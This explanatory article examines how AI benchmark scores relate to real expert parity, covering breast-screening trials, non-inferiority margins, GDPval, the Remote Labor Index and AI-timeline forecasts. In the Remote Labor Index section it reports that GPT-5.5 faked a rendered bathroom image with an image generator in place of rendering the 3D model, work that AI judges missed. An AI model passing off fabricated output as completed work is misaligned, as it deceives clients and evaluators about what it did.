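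Many trials were small and run at a single site. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a 2026 review, notes that more than half of the trials in Lam and colleagues' review were run at one center and that only 20.5% had a low overall risk of bias. Doctors at a single hospital may be unusually keen on the tool or have helped build it. The median trial in the 2010–2020 review had 435 participants. With two equal groups, a trial of that size can reliably detect a rise from 50% to about 63%, but not a rise to 55%. Small trials should therefore often miss modest benefits, so a very high published success rate is a little suspicious.

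The choice of endpoint probably matters most. Han and colleagues found that the successes mainly involved AI helping doctors detect more, or detect more accurately. Only a third of the trials in Lam and colleagues' review reported how patients responded to treatment. The randomized trial in Kenyan clinics would count as a success by its ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans, but not by its main outcome, treatment failure.

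Trials also give a skewed picture of headline comparisons in general, because they are expensive and developers tend to run them on systems they already expect to work. Most systems with an impressive benchmark score never reach a trial. Nobody has taken a random sample of headline comparisons and followed the systems into practice, so the share that fail is unknown. Law and software have no comparable set of trials.

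The reviews suggest that headline scores are often a poor guide to how much a medical AI system will help and whether patients will be healthier. They do not show that medical AI is usually useless outside the laboratory. The limits of headline scores apply even to breast screening, where the system tested by McKinney and colleagues beat the average radiologist by 11.5 points. That lead did not show how many interval cancers a screening program would prevent.

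### How benchmarks can understate AI's value

A benchmark can also make a system look less useful than it is. Ciurescu and colleagues estimate that AI reading mammograms alone has a sensitivity of about 73% and a specificity of about 92%. At that specificity it would wrongly flag about 76 of every 1,000 women without cancer, compared with 15 in MASAI. Programs set their thresholds differently, so the comparison is rough. Someone who saw only the standalone figures might still have rejected a technology that later improved Swedish screening. The AI could help because radiologists made the final decisions, and it sometimes noticed cancers they had missed.

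Most benchmarks also don't measure saved labor. If accuracy had been equal in both MASAI groups, a comparison of scores would have shown no difference. But 44% fewer readings would let the same radiologists screen about 1.8 times as many women, if reading were the only limit. Eisemann and colleagues point out that German radiologists read hundreds of mammograms a week, nearly all of them normal, and that screening programs don't have enough radiologists. Where a second reader isn't available, the realistic alternative to AI is one reader or a long wait.

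In mammography, experts perform worse in laboratory studies than in practice, a difference called the laboratory effect. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a test always overstates how well experts perform in practice. It may do so when experts are fresh and attentive in the study but tired and distracted at work, which is plausible for a doctor at the end of a night shift.

Users can also learn which cases to give the AI, while a benchmark usually scores it on all of them. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of the 60% of cases where it is confident and on 75% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 89.4%, which is lower than that of doctors who are right on 95% of cases in both groups. If the doctors give it only the cases where it is confident, overall accuracy rises to 97.4%, and they have 60% fewer cases to read.

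The German radiologists did something similar when they used the AI mainly for mammograms it had tagged "normal". They spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, with 15% fewer callbacks. This is a calculation rather than a trial result, and leaving the tagged mammograms unread would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found among them in the AI group.

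Handing work over selectively only helps if people can tell in advance where the AI is reliable. Vara's software showed them by tagging only the mammograms with its most confident classifications. Users of a chatbot that sounds equally confident about everything have to learn from experience where it is reliable, and the history of CAD suggests that experience alone may not be enough.

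## What a claim of expert parity needs to show

Expert parity means that an AI performs a stated task at least as well as a stated group of professionals. The claim "AI reads mammograms as well as experts" is too vague to test. A claim of parity needs six details before anyone can check it, all of which the Swedish breast screening trial supplied.

| Detail | In the Swedish trial |
|---|---|
| Task | Finding breast cancer on screening mammograms |
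| Cases | About 106,000 women who came for routine screening |
| Professionals and their tools | Two radiologists reading each mammogram without AI |
| AI alone or with people | One or two radiologists using the software |
| Outcome | Cancers diagnosed between screenings, over two years |
| Margin | Up to 20% more of these cancers would still count as no worse |

The trial supports parity only in this sense. It doesn't show that the software could replace both radiologists, or that it would do as well for women who already have symptoms.

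A claim also has to cover the software and instructions around a model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) imagine two medical services built on the same model. One passes a question about drug interactions straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. The services give different advice, so testing the model alone can't predict what both will do. The paper is about whether AI systems behave as intended, but its argument applies equally to skill.

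The test setup can greatly change an AI's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which launched the benchmark, says the model beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels, effectively reaching human level on this benchmark. His claim is properly limited because it names the test and the measure and doesn't mention any job.

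### How much worse still counts as equal

Two groups almost never get exactly the same score, so researchers need to decide how far the AI can score below the experts and still count as equal. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin.

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of cases and professionals on 92%, and each side gets *n* cases. The 95% interval for the AI's lead, in percentage points, is roughly

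−2 ± 196 × √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08)/*n*)

The result supports parity if even the bottom of the interval is within the margin, and counts against parity if the whole interval is beyond it.

| Cases for each side | Interval for the AI's lead | 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −7.6 to +3.6 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 1,000 | −4.5 to +0.5 | Parity | Unclear | Unclear |
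| 10,000 | −2.8 to −1.2 | Parity | Parity | Not parity |

In every row, the AI scores 90% and the experts score 92%. With 200 cases, a press release could truthfully report "no significant difference from experts", although the AI might be more than 7 points worse. With 10,000 cases, the AI is almost certainly worse than the experts, yet it passes a test that allows it to be up to 3 points worse. A gap that small may be acceptable if the AI is much cheaper or if patients would otherwise wait months.

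If professionals are right 92% of the time, they make 80 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and a 5-point margin would allow the AI to make 130. Researchers should base the margin on how much harm the extra mistakes would do. They should also set it before they see the results, because anyone who knows that the AI fell 2 points short can choose a margin wide enough for it to pass.

(The formula assumes that the two sides get different cases. If they judge the same ones, the interval is usually narrower.)

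### GDPval: experts choose between two pieces of work

Most headline comparisons cover one task in one profession. In 2025, two groups of researchers tried to cover paid work much more broadly.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager prepares a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Other experts in the same occupation then read the request and rank unlabeled work by people and AI models.

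The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals on a public set of 220 tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*

If some comparisons end in ties, an AI that matches professionals will have a win-or-tie rate above 50%. For example, if two equally good workers tie 14% of the time, each wins 43%, so each has a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro's rate was well above 57%, so on these tasks experts usually preferred its work to a professional's.

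Later ratings don't show how much models have improved relative to people. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first on its own version of GDPval with a rating of 1,890. Brand and Burnham explain that in this version an AI judge compares models only with one another. Because the comparison includes no human work, no rating from it can establish parity.

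GDPval also counts every loss equally. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They judged the model's work to be better in 23% of the sample. Experts who graded the same comparisons agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

The instructions were also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context.

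GDPval also estimates how much time GPT-5 would save an expert who reviewed its work and redid whatever wasn't good enough. A task took 404 minutes by hand, and a review took 109. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a professional, but an expert who had to review and repair its work would be only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With GPT-4o, the expert would have been slower than without AI. Even if the AI's work were always good enough, the time spent on reviews would limit the expert to about 3.7 times the original speed.

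### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the work?

The second test uses whole freelance projects that someone has already completed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 of them, mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements, music and web games. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

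An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files. Three evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Manus, the best agent in the first results, passed evaluation on 2.5% of projects. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of all AI work and missing parts in 35.7%. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

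Scores have since risen very quickly.

| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figure comes from Anthropic's comparison of its new model with others, as Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. In that comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

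Part of the rise probably came from better testing conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, models at first had one hour per project. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticized the work before submission. The choice of model also mattered, since results for the three models tested in July ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%, although Fable 5 had a larger budget.

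Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals for these rates. For 41.3% of 240 projects, the usual approximation gives a confidence interval of about 35% to 48%, so chance can't explain the increase since July.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but when almost every project fails, evaluators will agree on most of them however good or bad their judgment is. Two people who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative now that around two in five of the best model's projects pass.

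Human evaluators are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while people passed GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it was supposed to render from its 3D model. A judge can catch that only by opening the 3D file, and current AI judges often can't operate the software well enough to do so.

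### Why the two tests disagree

In February 2026, the top score was 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The gap remains when the same model takes both tests. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons at its highest reasoning setting, and succeeded on 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects at a medium setting.

The results probably differ mainly because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval mostly consists of research and writing tasks, delivered as text or office files. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it has far more design, video and 3D modeling, which have been harder for AI models.

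Brand and Burnham also point to project length, since the freelance projects take about four times as long. This may matter less than expected. Models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval, but in the July results for the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as projects got longer. Models failed some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding projects in minutes.

The tests also use different standards. A GDPval grader chooses the better of two pieces of work, and the chosen one may still need corrections. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI's work must be at least as good as work a client has already paid for, and good enough for a client to accept.

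Neither score measures the share of jobs that AI could do. Both tests give the AI a complete request and accept one final answer. They leave out teamwork, unwritten knowledge and clients who change their minds. Brand and Burnham expect that even very high scores would mean people delegating more of their work to AI and checking the results, rather than AI replacing whole professions. This is consistent with Epoch AI's test of models on its own work, in which none met the standard for an employee.

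### How definitions move forecasts

A forecast of when AI will reach expert level depends heavily on how the forecaster defines "expert level". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a very demanding definition, under which AI must beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median AI expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, in 2047.

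Three parts of this definition push the date back.

- **Every occupation.** The slowest one sets the date. If an AI had a 95% chance of reaching the standard in each of 44 occupations, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 10% chance of reaching it in all 44. In reality, progress in one occupation usually comes with progress in others, so the chance would be higher, but still below 95%.
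- **The 90th percentile.** Suppose accountants average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If their scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth start at about 83. An AI that has just matched the average and gains four points a year will need another three years to get there.
- **Beating professionals.** An AI that ties with them, or that falls short by less than a margin, would count as equal in many clinical trials but not here.

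The condition "this century" works the other way, because it leaves out the possibility that the milestone takes longer or never arrives.

Someone who expects AI to beat the average professional at most written tasks by 2027 could therefore give 2050 as the date for this milestone without contradicting themselves. A headline that reported either date as "when AI will match experts" would mislead readers.

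The institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. By November the best score was ten times as high, so some of the forecasters might give earlier dates today.

### Most forecasters expected too little

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

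Todd is more bullish than most, but he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July.

This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a task will stay out of AI's reach for many years. It is weaker evidence about the effect on patients or clients, because FrontierMath has the limits of any benchmark, and revenue measures what customers pay for AI rather than what they gain from it. An underestimate of 18 months of progress makes a date before 2047 more plausible for a milestone that covers every occupation, but it doesn't prove that 2047 is too late.

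### Field studies test old models

The strongest objection to relying on field studies is that they describe models one or two generations old. Recruiting people, following them and publishing the results takes time. The UK experiment with members of the public, for example, appeared in 2026 but used models from 2024. METR found in early 2025 that AI slowed programmers down, and within a year its later data pointed to a speedup.

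A newer model is likely to be better at whatever the trial tested, because progress has been broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, who judged AI's performance on over 6,000 written work tasks. They found that AI has mostly improved continuously across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps on a few.

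Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a fixed set of benchmark questions also becomes less informative as models improve, though researchers can usually replace the questions faster than they can repeat a trial.

How much the objection matters depends on why the AI helped less than its score suggested.

| Cause of the gap | What a better model can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
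| Unrepresentative cases | Its own errors on ordinary cases | The need to test on ordinary cases |
| Missing information | Poor questions | Facts that the patient or client doesn't know or mention |
| A weak comparison group | Nothing, unless it also beats the strongest group | Doubt about how it compares with specialists |
| Narrow scoring | Some faults that the score ignores | Doubt about whether the work is usable |
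| How people use the answer | Unclear explanations | People who reject good advice or accept bad advice |
| Checking | Mistakes that someone has to repair | Time spent finding out whether there are any |
| Limits later in the process | Steps that AI can take over | Steps that need a person, a machine or a patient's recovery |

Two trials described earlier show the difference. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers rejected most of the AI's suggestions, so better suggestions could clearly help, and those from newer models apparently have. In the Kenyan clinics, the AI's alerts were usually right, but clinicians often didn't follow them fully and many patients would have recovered anyway, neither of which a more accurate model could do much to change.

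"They should have used a newer model" is a good response to a disappointing trial if the AI was often wrong, but not if it was usually right and the result still didn't improve. Researchers can keep a trial useful for longer by reporting how often the AI was right, how often people followed it and how long checking took. Readers can then roughly estimate what a newer model would do, if only the AI's accuracy has changed since.

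### Two opposite mistakes

Claiming expert parity from a benchmark result extends that result beyond the tasks tested. In autumn 2025, the best agent passed on only 2.5% of freelance projects, so it would have been badly wrong to read GDPval's 47.6% that year as proof that AI could do half of professional work. This mistake can be expensive, as it was with computer-aided detection in American breast screening.

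It is a mistake to dismiss a capability because an early deployment failed, since later systems may succeed. Someone who took the 2.5% as proof that freelancers had nothing to worry about for years would have been wrong within 13 months. Similarly, a breast screening clinic that gave up on software after the first generation could have missed the much better results of the second.

Evidence of what AI can do stays valid longer than evidence of what it can't. If a model has done a task reliably under realistic conditions, later models can usually do it too, but a finding that a model failed may be out of date by the time it is published. Old failures are still worth studying for their causes, since a new model doesn't eliminate slow checks or ignored advice.

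### What to look for in the next headline

- Which cases did the researchers use, and how often do such cases come up in ordinary work?
- Who were the professionals, and did they have their usual tools, colleagues and time?
- Did the AI work alone, and did someone else collect the facts for it?
- Who or what judged the answers, and would a client or employer have accepted them?
- How large is the interval around the difference, and did the researchers set a margin in advance?
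- Did anyone measure the final result, including the time spent on checking and the harm from mistakes?
- Which model did they test, when, and with what software around it?
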